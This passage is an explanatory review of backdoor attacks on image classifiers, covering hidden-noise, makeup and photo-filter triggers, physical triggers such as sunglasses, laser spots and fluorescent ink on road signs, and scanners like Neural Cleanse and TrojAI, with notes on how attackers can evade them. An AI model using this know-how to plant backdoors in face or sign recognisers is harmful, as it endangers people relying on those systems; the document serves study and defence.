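Hiding more data in an image makes the trigger easier for a network to learn but also easier to see. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) found this trade-off with hidden text, where networks had trouble learning from a short message. The data is hidden in the last bits of the pixel values, which JPEG compression usually scrambles. Photographing a printout would also destroy them, so the attacker has to be able to edit the file that the network receives.

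In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained one network to hide a short string in a picture and another to read it back. The first network adds slight noise that differs for each picture, and this noise is the trigger. On photographs of 100 celebrities, poisoning 10% of the training images made the attack succeed every time, while accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, compared with 97.3% without the backdoor. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 95%.

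The triggers were less specific to individual pictures for faces than for objects. When the researchers added the noise made for one picture to another, it worked only 23.3% of the time on ImageNet but 98.1% of the time on faces. They suggest this is because faces resemble one another.

The noise changed colour values by up to about 91 out of 255 on the face pictures, compared with 23 for a square blended in at 10% strength. Li and colleagues thought their pictures looked natural and the blended square was more obvious, particularly on dark backgrounds. They may be right, because people notice shapes more easily than scattered noise, but they didn't test this on viewers.

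The hiding network follows the design of StegaStamp, a system for hiding links in printed photographs. Its triggers might therefore survive printing better than those made with the last-bits method. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) uses the same design to make triggers for models taken from phone apps. The attacker still has to run each new picture through the hiding network before using it.

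A visual style can also serve as the trigger. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2021), Cheng, Liu and colleagues used 250 photographs of sunsets to train a generator that gives any picture a sunset look. As with WaNet, the network first learned a shortcut, in this case responding to anything purplish. The researchers generated pictures that contained only the shortcut, labelled them correctly and retrained the network, repeating this until it relied on subtler features. The attacker needs full control of training.

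### Smiles, filters and makeup

People notice small changes to a face, so a pattern is harder to hide there than on a road sign. But they also expect faces to change. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used facial changes that were unlikely to look odd, partly because travellers must take off glasses and hats at passport gates, so an attacker could not rely on these as triggers.

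In the first experiment, the trigger was a filter from FaceApp, a popular photo-editing app. The photographs showed ten celebrities from VGGFace2, and the backdoor was meant to make the network identify one particular person as another. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the filter that makes a face younger succeeded 94.7% of the time, the smile filter 89.5%, the ageing filter 85% and the makeup filter 68.4%. Clean accuracy was between 90 and 94%. The success rates match fractions of 19 or 20 pictures (18 out of 19 is 94.7%), so a single picture would change each rate by about 5 points.

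The second experiment used real expressions in CelebA photographs, this time with identity labels. In the stronger version, half the training pictures were poisoned. A smile then triggered the backdoor in nine of ten test pictures, a slightly open mouth in eight, raised eyebrows in seven and narrowed eyes in six, though ten pictures are too few to rank the expressions. With a third of the training pictures poisoned, the open mouth worked in only three.

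Another drawback of using an expression as a trigger is that other people make it too. This backdoor gives the target's name to anybody who smiles, so in an office or on a phone the system's owner would soon notice it. It would be better hidden at a passport gate where travellers normally keep a straight face.

Sarkar and colleagues used image hashes, short codes that are similar for similar pictures, to measure how noticeable the filters were. The filtered faces scored 92 to 97% similarity to the originals. But on one of the two hashes, a face with bright purple sunglasses added scored 92.2%, the same as one with the ageing filter, so these scores are weak evidence of what a person would notice.

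In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to copy makeup from one face to another. The generator chooses among 16 reference faces for each training picture, so the poisoned pictures don't all look alike, but it uses a single style for the attack itself. Halfway through training, the attacker adjusts the generator to suit the half-trained network and replaces the poisoned pictures.

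The paper says the attacker only needs to query the network and poison its data. This understates the access needed, because the adjustment uses the network's internal features and requires swapping pictures partway through training, which few outsiders could do. The attacker could skip the adjustment, though, because the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate without it (95.4% on PubFig and 99.7% on VGGFace2).

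Sun and colleagues also tried the earlier attacks on the same faces. These are averages over three networks, in per cent:

| Attack | Success, PubFig | Clean accuracy, PubFig | Success, VGGFace2 | Clean accuracy, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0 | – | 98.7 |
| White square | 100 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 11.1 | 85.8 | 49.0 | 98.3 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 25.0 | 85.4 | 68.1 | 98.3 |
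| Warp (WaNet) | 23.6 | 80.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Hidden string (Li and colleagues) | 58.1 | 69.2 | 100 | 76.9 |
| Makeup | 96.0 | 89.4 | 99.8 | 98.4 |

Several attacks did much worse here than in their inventors' own experiments. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures of the warp and the hidden string on PubFig to the small number of pictures, 72 for each of 62 people. The results for stripes and reflections are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack, but these two are clean-label attacks, which can alter only the target's own pictures, and those made up just 1.6% of the PubFig set and 0.4% of the VGGFace2 set.

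The makeup attack could poison 10% of the training images because it labels other people's faces with the target's name. On PubFig, more than 80% of the pictures under that name then show somebody else, so an inspector could spot the mislabelling without noticing the makeup.

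## Do triggers work on real objects in front of a camera?

Most of the triggers so far have been pixels edited into an image file. An attacker who edits the file can make the trigger in the attack identical to the one in the training images. A real object looks different from one picture to the next. It looks smaller from further away, turns when the person wearing it turns their head, changes colour with the light, and loses detail when the camera blurs or compresses the picture. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the faint patterns people find hardest to see can also be too faint for a camera to pick up.

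Small changes to a trigger's position or brightness can greatly reduce how often it works. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks with a 3×3 black and grey square in one corner. The attack succeeded every time when the square was in the same place as in training, but less than half the time when they moved it by two or three pixels. Those two or three pixels would equal about 4 to 6 cm on a 60 cm road sign that filled a 32×32 picture. Darkening the grey pixels also made the trigger much less reliable.

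The attacker can get around this by varying the trigger during training. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images, the square worked almost every time on mirrored or shrunken test images. They also printed a few pictures and photographed them from near and far. The network trained on varied triggers gave the target label for all of them, while the ordinary backdoored network did not.

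### A black square on a forehead

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, ran a similar comparison with a real face. They trained a recogniser on 100 people from YouTube Faces, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The triggers were a 6 cm black square, a black triangle and black-framed glasses. In the "simple" scene the attacker faced the camera in good conditions, and in the "complex" scene the angle, distance and light varied. These are average attack success rates over five target people, in per cent, with 20 photographs per setting:

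| Trigger | Simple scene | Complex scene | Simple scene, varied training | Complex scene, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91 | 5 | 99 | 78 |
| Square on chin | 87 | 10 | 97 | 75 |
| Triangle | 96 | 11 | 97 | 82 |
| Glasses | 96 | 9 | 100 | 79 |

Without varied training, the backdoor was almost useless in the complex scene. Varied training meant randomly changing the size, angle, tilt and brightness of the poisoned pictures in every round and adding noise. An attacker who can only supply pictures has no access to those rounds. Adding altered copies of the pictures in advance might work nearly as well, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't separate the effects of angle, distance and light.

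### Ten volunteers and seven objects

The best-known study of physical triggers is *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs, and in the other 2,670 they wore one of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

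The researchers started from three networks already trained on faces and retrained the last two layers to name the volunteers. They used dirty-label poisoning at a rate of 25%, and repeated each attack with all ten volunteers as the target. The table gives average attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets, in per cent:

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 10 (100) | 10 (100) | 10 (99) |
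| Dots | 100 (98) | 96 (90) | 98 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 94 (99) | 100 (100) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 95 (92) | 99 (90) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 95 (93) | 99 (90) |
| White tape | 98 (98) | 81 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 98 (94) | 99 (100) |
| Earrings | 69 (92) | 85 (63) | 58 (89) |

The 10% in the first row is chance agreement, because a network that gives every photograph one of ten names scores exactly 10% when averaged over all ten targets, whatever the photographs show.

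Averaging over the targets also controls for the possibility that sunglasses merely confused the networks. Confusion might lead them to mistake everyone for the same one or two people, but it could not make them choose whichever volunteer the researchers had picked, so the high success rates must come from the backdoor.

The paper says that all the objects except earrings had success rates above 90% with negligible loss of accuracy. That is true of VGG16, but white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet, and the dots lowered clean accuracy by 9 or 10 points on the two networks other than VGG16. An owner who expected nearly perfect accuracy would notice such a loss.

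A poisoning rate of 25% is also high for a single target. Wenger and colleagues kept a fifth of the clean photographs for testing, which left about 428 for training, or 43 per person. To reach 25%, the attacker must add about 143 photographs with the object, all labelled with the target's name. More than three quarters of the photographs with that label then show the object, mostly on other people.

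The test photographs were also easy because the researchers split each object's photographs at random between poisoning and testing, so the network had almost certainly been trained on photographs of each volunteer wearing the same object, labelled with the target's name. In their experiment with five glasses wearers, Chen and colleagues instead left the tested person out of training, and their results varied much more. The high rates in the table therefore apply to an attacker who has put photographs of their own face into the training set, and may not hold for an accomplice who borrows the sunglasses later.

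Xue and colleagues criticise the study for using nearly ideal conditions and test photographs that closely resembled the training ones. According to the study's *Supplementary Materials*, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and the attack succeeded on 95% of the still pictures of their faces taken from the video. This partly answers the criticism, but the people and the bandana were still the same.

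Wenger and colleagues also added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs. The sunglasses and bandana, the two largest objects, still worked as triggers when the image was so poor that the network had trouble recognising ordinary faces. With some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with clean accuracy, so an attacker would gain little by choosing a small trigger for a poor camera.

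### Why the earrings did worse

Wenger and colleagues suspected that earrings worked poorly as triggers because of their position. Size doesn't explain the poor results, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. They used a class activation map, which shows how much each region of a picture contributes to the network's answer. In the network with the earring backdoor, the regions that contributed most were on the face whether or not the person wore earrings.

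They then moved the triggers. Using image-editing software, they put the earrings in the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana on the neck, and retrained the networks for each position. The results, in per cent, were:

| Object | Network | Success on face | Success off face | Clean accuracy, on face | Clean accuracy, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99 | 69 | 100 | 91 |
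| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98 | 58 | 85 | 88 |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100 | 86 | 93 | 63 |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98 | 72 | 100 | 93 |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99 | 88 | 100 | 66 |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98 | 95 | 94 | 64 |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99 | 81 | 100 | 90 |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 78 |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95 | 100 | 98 | 82 |

On VGG16, all of the objects work as triggers on the face and work less well off it. On DenseNet, sunglasses on the neck succeeded more often than sunglasses on the nose, though clean accuracy suffered. The researchers' conclusion that triggers fail when they are not on the face is therefore too simple for DenseNet.

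The supplement's explanation is that if the network can't easily detect the trigger, it can still reduce its loss on the poisoned pictures by linking the faces in them to the target's name. It then gives that name to some of the same people when they wear nothing unusual, and the supplement shows that many of the errors on clean pictures were of this kind. Such a network's success rate is therefore high partly because it gives the target's name too often, with or without the trigger.

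The position effect may also depend on how the researchers trained the networks. The layers they left unchanged came from networks trained to tell people apart, and earrings don't help much with that because people change them. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned pictures might learn to detect earrings more easily.

### Attackers with less control

In the main experiment, the attacker could add pictures of everyone the network was trained to recognise. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, such as a crowdworker who supplies only part of the data. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from PubFig, so the attacker controlled 10 of 75 classes. A quarter of the attacker's own pictures were poisoned, so the rate across the whole training set was lower. The target was always one of the public figures.

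On VGG16, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana, 97% with the outline tattoo, 85% with the dots and 68% with white tape. Clean accuracy was between 96 and 100%. These figures are in one way more convincing than those in the main experiment, because the target was not among the people wearing the objects, so correctly naming a volunteer could never count as a successful attack. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, the success rates for sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

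The attacker may not need photographs of anyone wearing the object. The researchers photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean pictures for training. The real objects then triggered the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones. This makes poisoning much easier, because the attacker can use existing pictures of faces and doesn't have to wear the object until the system is running.

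### Hats, headbands and false alarms

People wearing something similar to a physical trigger can set off the backdoor by accident, a problem that pixel patterns mostly avoid. In a test described in the supplement, the volunteers wore 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that did so most often.

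The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories set it off about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This selectivity depended on the clean data, in which three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses. Their photographs taught the network that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time.

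An attacker can reduce false alarms by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects, but this did not eliminate the false alarms in the test with bandanas. In an office where people wear hats, the owner might discover the backdoor before the attacker uses it.

### The same idea with correct labels

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, collected a larger set of 21,238 photographs, though again with ten volunteers and seven main objects. They used hidden-trigger attacks, which add slight noise to correctly labelled pictures of the target so that the trained network mistakes one particular person wearing the object for the target. They altered 10% of the target's pictures, or roughly 1% of the training set.

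With sunglasses and the stronger of two noise levels, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time for all five pairs of attacker and target tested. At half that noise level, the rates for the same pairs ranged from 0 to 98%. Results with other objects also varied between pairs. A face mask worked 94% of the time for one pair and 59% for another, while a sticker worked 0% of the time for the first and 65% for the second. Earrings rarely worked for either pair, at 11% and 2%.

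The study also shows why an unpoisoned network is a useful control. Before any poisoning, a network identified one volunteer in sunglasses as a second volunteer in 26% of photographs. Dao and colleagues attribute this partly to the second volunteer's dark eyeglasses, which appear in most of that person's training pictures. An attacker who can choose the target can exploit such resemblances.

### Laser spots on road signs

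"BadNets" tested a physical trigger on road signs with a single photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Three later studies tested more signs, using triggers that are less conspicuous or that the attacker can switch off.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaserGuider*, used a spot of laser light as the trigger. They cropped 16,130 training pictures of signs from TT100K, a collection of Chinese street scenes, and drew artificial laser spots on 5% of them. They then took 676 photographs of real signs in city streets with red, green or blue laser spots on them. The person with the laser stood over 30 metres from the sign, and the photographer stood between 5 and 30 metres from it.

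The attack succeeded on 90.5% of the photographs with red spots, 93.2% with green and 95.3% with blue. A network without the backdoor never gave any of these photographs the target label. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, from 96.8%.

These success rates are probably too high, because the researchers designed the attack using the same real photographs they tested it on. Their first attempt succeeded less than 40% of the time. They then varied the appearance and position of the drawn spots, retrained the network each time and kept the versions that scored best on those photographs. Putting the spots in random positions helped most, which fits what Li and colleagues found with the square. The chosen settings also worked on three other types of network, with success rates from 71 to 99.5%, but these were measured on the same photographs.

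The test also favoured the attacker because the team kept the laser off the signs' lettering, took two to five pictures of each arrangement and cropped them neatly. The attack still failed when the spot was too bright or too dim. Some overexposed blue spots looked like a slanted arrow, which made the network read a wrong sign other than the intended one. The paper doesn't break the results down by distance or light. It also gives no success rate for spots drawn digitally, so the gap between digital and physical success is unknown.

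### Ink that shows under ultraviolet light

In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) marked signs with fluorescent ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it. They trained networks on sets of German, Belgian and Chinese signs at a poisoning rate of 5%. With the marks added digitally, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on each set, averaged over four networks.

For the physical test, the researchers put a sign on a tripod on a closed road and photographed it from 1 to 4 metres, at up to 25 degrees to either side. By day, the attack succeeded 90 to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. At 3 and 4 metres the marks were not clearly visible, so there was no result. At night, the success rate was 90 to 100% up to 3 metres and fell to as low as 50% at 4 metres.

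The average from the digital tests does not show this dependence on distance and light. Even at night, the trigger was already weakening at a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in under 0.3 seconds.

The paper doesn't state the number of trials. Every reported rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten photographs per position. A trigger that worked 80% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of succeeding in all ten, so a reported 100% is a rough estimate.

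### Chipped paint and a coloured lens

In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried two triggers that a passer-by might not recognise as tampering. One imitates paint flaking off the edge of a sign. The other is a coloured filter over the car's camera, which tints the whole picture. Both attacks used the GTSRB and TSRD datasets and a 5% poisoning rate.

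| Trigger | Physical test | Digital success (%) | Physical success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped paint | 1,000 photographs of 10 signs | 96.1–99.7 | 91.5–93.5 |
| Coloured filter | 3 filters, number of photographs not stated | 96.5–98.8 | 90.5–96.2 |

For the same dataset and network, the chipped paint lost 3 to 8 points when moved from image files to real signs, and the filters lost 2 to 7. These losses are much smaller than those Xue and colleagues found with faces, but the paper on signs doesn't give the distances or the lighting, so its photographs may have been closer to the "simple" scene. A filter should be less sensitive to distance and angle because it stays fixed to the camera and changes every picture in much the same way, but the attacker has to reach the car to attach it.

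The physical results may also contain a copying error. Four clean accuracies for one network on the German signs match, to two decimal places, those for a different network on the Chinese signs.

As with the bandana, the backdoor did not respond only to its intended trigger. In digital tests without any countermeasure, randomly chipped paint set it off 81 to 88% of the time, so any worn sign could have revealed it. Jiang and colleagues reduced this rate to almost nothing by adding correctly labelled pictures with other patterns of chipping to the training data.

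### Few people, few signs and many poisoned pictures

These studies establish that physical triggers can work, but they tested too few people and signs to estimate how often they would. The main face study used 3,205 photographs of only ten people, so its sample size for predicting whether a trigger would work on another person's face is ten. The chipped-paint test covered ten signs.

The need for a high poisoning rate is a less serious limitation for faces. Wenger and colleagues say their attacker needs to control 15 to 25% of the training data, but Xue and colleagues succeeded in simple scenes with 0.5%, or 50 pictures among 10,000. However, each person had only 100 training pictures, so a third of those under the target's name were still poisoned.

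For signs, a 5% poisoning rate means 806 pictures in the laser study and would mean about 1,960 in GTSRB. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1% in digital tests, the fluorescent marks still worked 91% of the time on the German signs but only 9% on the much smaller Belgian set, so the number of poisoned pictures may matter more than the percentage. The closest test to a physical one at a lower rate is by Xu and colleagues, who split their 5% between red and green spots with the same target label. With half as many poisoned pictures for each colour, success on the real signs fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

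## Can a model be inspected for a backdoor before use?

Someone who downloads a trained traffic-sign model has its weights and perhaps a few hundred ordinary pictures to test it on. They rarely have the training set, and they don't know the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures reveals little about whether the model has a backdoor, so most scanners try to reconstruct the trigger or look for evidence of one in the network's behaviour or weights.

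### Working backwards to the trigger

The best-known scanner, introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is based on the idea that a backdoor lets a small change to an image produce one particular label. In the earlier worked example, nine white pixels make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit. Making the model classify it as a warning sign would presumably require changing much of the picture.

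The scanner treats each label in turn as the possible target label $t$ and searches for the smallest patch that turns every picture into $t$. The patch has two parts, a pattern $\Delta$ of colours and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

This is the blending formula from the glasses attack, with a separate $\alpha$ for every pixel. Where $m$ is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the mask and the pattern while the network's weights stay fixed. It minimises

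$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{clean}} L\big(f(x'),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

The first sum is small when the patched pictures get the label $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the patch shrinks but still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

After one search per label, the scanner checks whether any mask is abnormally small. Suppose a network has seven labels, with mask sizes of 100, 104, 96, 108, 92, 101 and 20. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 0, 4, 4, 8, 8, 1 and 80, and the median of those is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve, gives about 5.9. The seventh label is 80 below the median, so its score is 80 / 5.9, or about 13.5. The next highest score is 1.3. Since the threshold is 2,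 the scanner reports a backdoor with the seventh label as its target.

Medians matter here because the outlier would distort an average. The mean of the seven sizes is 89 and the standard deviation is about 31, mostly because of the 20. The seventh label would then be only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, barely over the threshold.

### Results on signs and faces

Wang and colleagues planted white squares in networks for digits, road signs and faces. They also scanned two face networks that Liu and colleagues had altered using triggers computed from the network. Every backdoored network had a label that scored above 3, and no label in the clean versions reached 2. These are the results for signs and faces:

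| Network | Labels | Real trigger (pixels) | Recovered mask (pixels) | Clean labels wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| VGG-Face, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

For the white squares, the scanner found a patch in the right place and, on signs, of nearly the right size. For Liu and colleagues' triggers, it found much smaller patches that looked different and were elsewhere in the picture, but still triggered the backdoor. So the scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's pattern, but whoever runs the scanner then wouldn't know what to look for on people's faces.

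Chance could account for the 23 false flags on YouTube Faces. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of the 1,283 labels, or 29, would fall below the threshold. The absence of flags in the clean version of the same network is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues argue that false flags do little harm because they point to labels that are easier to attack. That may satisfy an owner who wants to strengthen the network, but such flags are poor grounds for accusing a supplier of sabotage.

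### One search per person

On YouTube Faces, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so searching all 1,283 people took 5.2 hours. The two VGG-Face networks are larger and recognise 2,622 people each, and a full scan of one could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues found that the infected label usually stands out after a few steps. They therefore stopped all the searches early, then finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for 100 random labels, which served as a comparison. This cut the time for YouTube Faces to 1.3 hours. The scan still found the infected label, and it wrongly flagged nine others instead of 23.

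This shortcut saves time only if the trigger works on everybody. If it works only on pictures of one person, a search over everyone's pictures may find no small patch, and the scanner has to try each pair of source and target separately. With 1,283 people, this takes about 1.6 million searches, or about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues tested the pairwise version only on handwritten digits, where it worked. They suggested a faster way to search the pairs but left testing it to later work.

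The attacker can also make the target label stand out less:

- **Large triggers.** On the German signs, the outlier test stopped working once the white square was larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. On YouTube Faces it coped with triggers covering up to 39%.
- **Many target labels.** If four of the seven masks in the example were around 20, the median would be around 20 too, and none of them would seem unusually small. On the signs, the test became unreliable much sooner, with more than eight of the 43 labels infected. The infected labels still had smaller masks than the clean ones, so a person looking through the recovered patches might notice them.

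The scanner still detected the backdoor in all four networks tested when the trigger was a square of random colours. It did badly when the triggers were the real objects used by Wenger and colleagues, which are larger and vary from picture to picture.

### Stimulating neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts from the network's neurons instead of its labels. Using a few clean pictures, it raises one neuron's output through a range of values while keeping the others unchanged. In the worked example, raising the trigger filter's output from 0 to 1 adds 8 to the "speed limit" score, whatever sign is in the picture. An ordinary edge detector should have no such effect. When ABS finds a suspicious neuron, it searches for a pattern that activates the neuron and checks whether adding that pattern to real pictures changes their labels.

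ABS works best if one neuron is enough to set off the backdoor. An attacker could spread the effect over many neurons so that none of them does much alone. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadBone* that the available version of ABS works only on networks for CIFAR-10, so it can't scan a sign reader or a face recogniser without further work.

### Learning from other people's backdoors

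Another approach is to train many networks, plant backdoors in half of them, and teach a second program to tell the two groups apart. MNTD feeds pictures to each network and learns from the outputs. Other scanners, including the one in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), use only the weights, so their users need no pictures.

Kolouri and colleagues train up to ten synthetic images, called Universal Litmus Patterns, together with a classifier that detects backdoors from networks' responses to them. To check a new network, an inspector shows it the patterns and runs the classifier on its scores. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern comes to resemble a collection of many triggers, so a network with a backdoor is likely to react to some part of it.

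For road signs, they trained 2,000 networks of each of two designs, using half to learn the patterns and the rest for testing. The test networks had triggers and pairs of classes that were absent from the training half. They measured AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. The patterns scored 0.90 on one design and 0.96 on the other. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.74 on the first design and was not tried on the second.

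The comparison is not quite fair to Neural Cleanse, because the adapted version was given the trigger's size and lacked the penalty on mask size that the original relies on. Checking one network took about 20 milliseconds with the patterns and 30 minutes with the adapted search, but the first figure leaves out the time needed to train a thousand networks beforehand. Training them makes sense for a company that checks many similar models, but very little sense for somebody who has downloaded one.

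The patterns partly carried over to triggers of another size. Patterns learned from 7×7 triggers scored 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and those learned from 5×5 triggers scored 0.80 on networks with 7×7 ones. The patterns failed against an attacker who had a copy of the scanner and trained the backdoored network to pass it. These networks still responded differently from clean ones, so a scanner retrained on examples of them might catch them, at least until the attacker obtained the new version.

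### Nineteen thousand networks

The largest test of scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020 and published its results in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams received some of these networks to develop their scanners. The US standards institute NIST then ran the scanners on its own computers, using networks the teams had never seen, so nobody could adjust a scanner after looking at the answers.

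In the early rounds, which used artificial traffic signs, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon. The organisers made these backdoors harder to find than one triggered by a white square on any sign. Some worked only on one class of sign, or only when the trigger was in one position or one colour, and a network could have up to four backdoors. Others used a colour filter over the whole picture, which a search for a small patch can't find. The organisers also added triggers to training images of signs they weren't meant to affect and kept the correct labels, so that the networks learned when a trigger should work as well as what it looked like.

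Methods that reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, had the following AUC in the image rounds. The lowest score is given where more than one team is listed:

| Round | Task | Best team | Lowest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | Classification | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Classification | 0.93 | 0.61 |
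| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
| September 2022 | Classification | 0.86 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | – |

The test sets had between 100 and 288 networks, so differences of two or three hundredths mean little. The gap between teams is much larger, which suggests that building and tuning a scanner well matters about as much as the idea behind it.

Some of the improvements made scanning faster. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, switches between labels during the search, giving more time to those whose patches are small or shrinking fastest. It also chooses some labels at random so that it doesn't permanently drop the right one. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

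Object detectors, such as the BadNets sign detector, were slower still to scan, because each picture contains many possible boxes. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per network, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN took only a few minutes because it concentrated on the most suspicious pairs of classes and boxes, and it averaged 94% accuracy on 594 detectors. But according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), ODSCAN failed on every attack that affects a whole scene. The scanner in that paper examines the detector's class predictions before overlapping boxes are discarded, and it identified these attacks perfectly in most of the settings tested. ODSCAN had also scored well on the attacks it was built for, so the new scanner may also fail on other kinds of attack.

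Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger networks. Analysing the weights was quicker and worked best on small networks when the scanner had plenty of known examples to learn from. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

False alarms were a problem throughout. An honestly trained network can learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and a scanner can mistake a small patch that exploits one for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans. A scanner called Ex-Ray is designed to filter them out by comparing what the patch changes inside the network with what normally distinguishes the two classes. If the two largely overlap, the patch is treated as a false alarm. This raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

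The teams also achieved their good scores under conditions that a real buyer seldom has. In most rounds, they could study hundreds of labelled networks made in the same way as the test networks. Their scanners tended to overfit to one round and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which the buyer of a single network may not know. Some teams adapted their methods to work with few or no examples, but Reese and colleagues still list this as an area for further research.

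### Searching for sunglasses

A patch of coloured specks may reveal a backdoor, but a guard can't tell from it which accessory to watch for. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to identify the accessory. They trained 50 face recognisers on YouTube Faces, each with a backdoor triggered by a different accessory, such as red sunglasses, a hat or a fake moustache.

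Their method first computes a patch much as Neural Cleanse does, with an extra penalty that favours smooth shapes over scattered pixels. It then fits each of 50 accessories from a catalogue to the patch at the best position and size, pastes it onto clean faces and counts how often the network labels them as the target. This put an accessory of the right type and colour among the top five in 37 of the 50 networks (74%). Pasting every accessory at many positions and sizes, without computing a patch first, did so in 28 networks (56%).

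Adding 101 irrelevant objects to the catalogue reduced the scores to 68% and 38%, so the first step helps more when there are more objects to search. Of ten backdoors that needed two accessories at once, the method found the right pair for two, and the brute-force search found it for none.

This is a useful advance on coloured specks, but the test favoured the method in several ways. The method already had the target's name when it searched for the accessory. The defender's catalogue contained the same five kinds of accessory as the attacker's, in slightly different versions, so it would not cover an attacker who used a temporary tattoo. Although the title refers to physical triggers, the researchers pasted all the accessories into image files.

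Deciding whether a network has a backdoor proved harder. Raj and colleagues ran the search for every name on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, which gave an AUC of 0.82. At the threshold they chose, the method caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged networks would have one. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms are accidental backdoors, similar to the natural ones in TrojAI, which would mean that many clean face recognisers can be fooled by some hat or pair of glasses.

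### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

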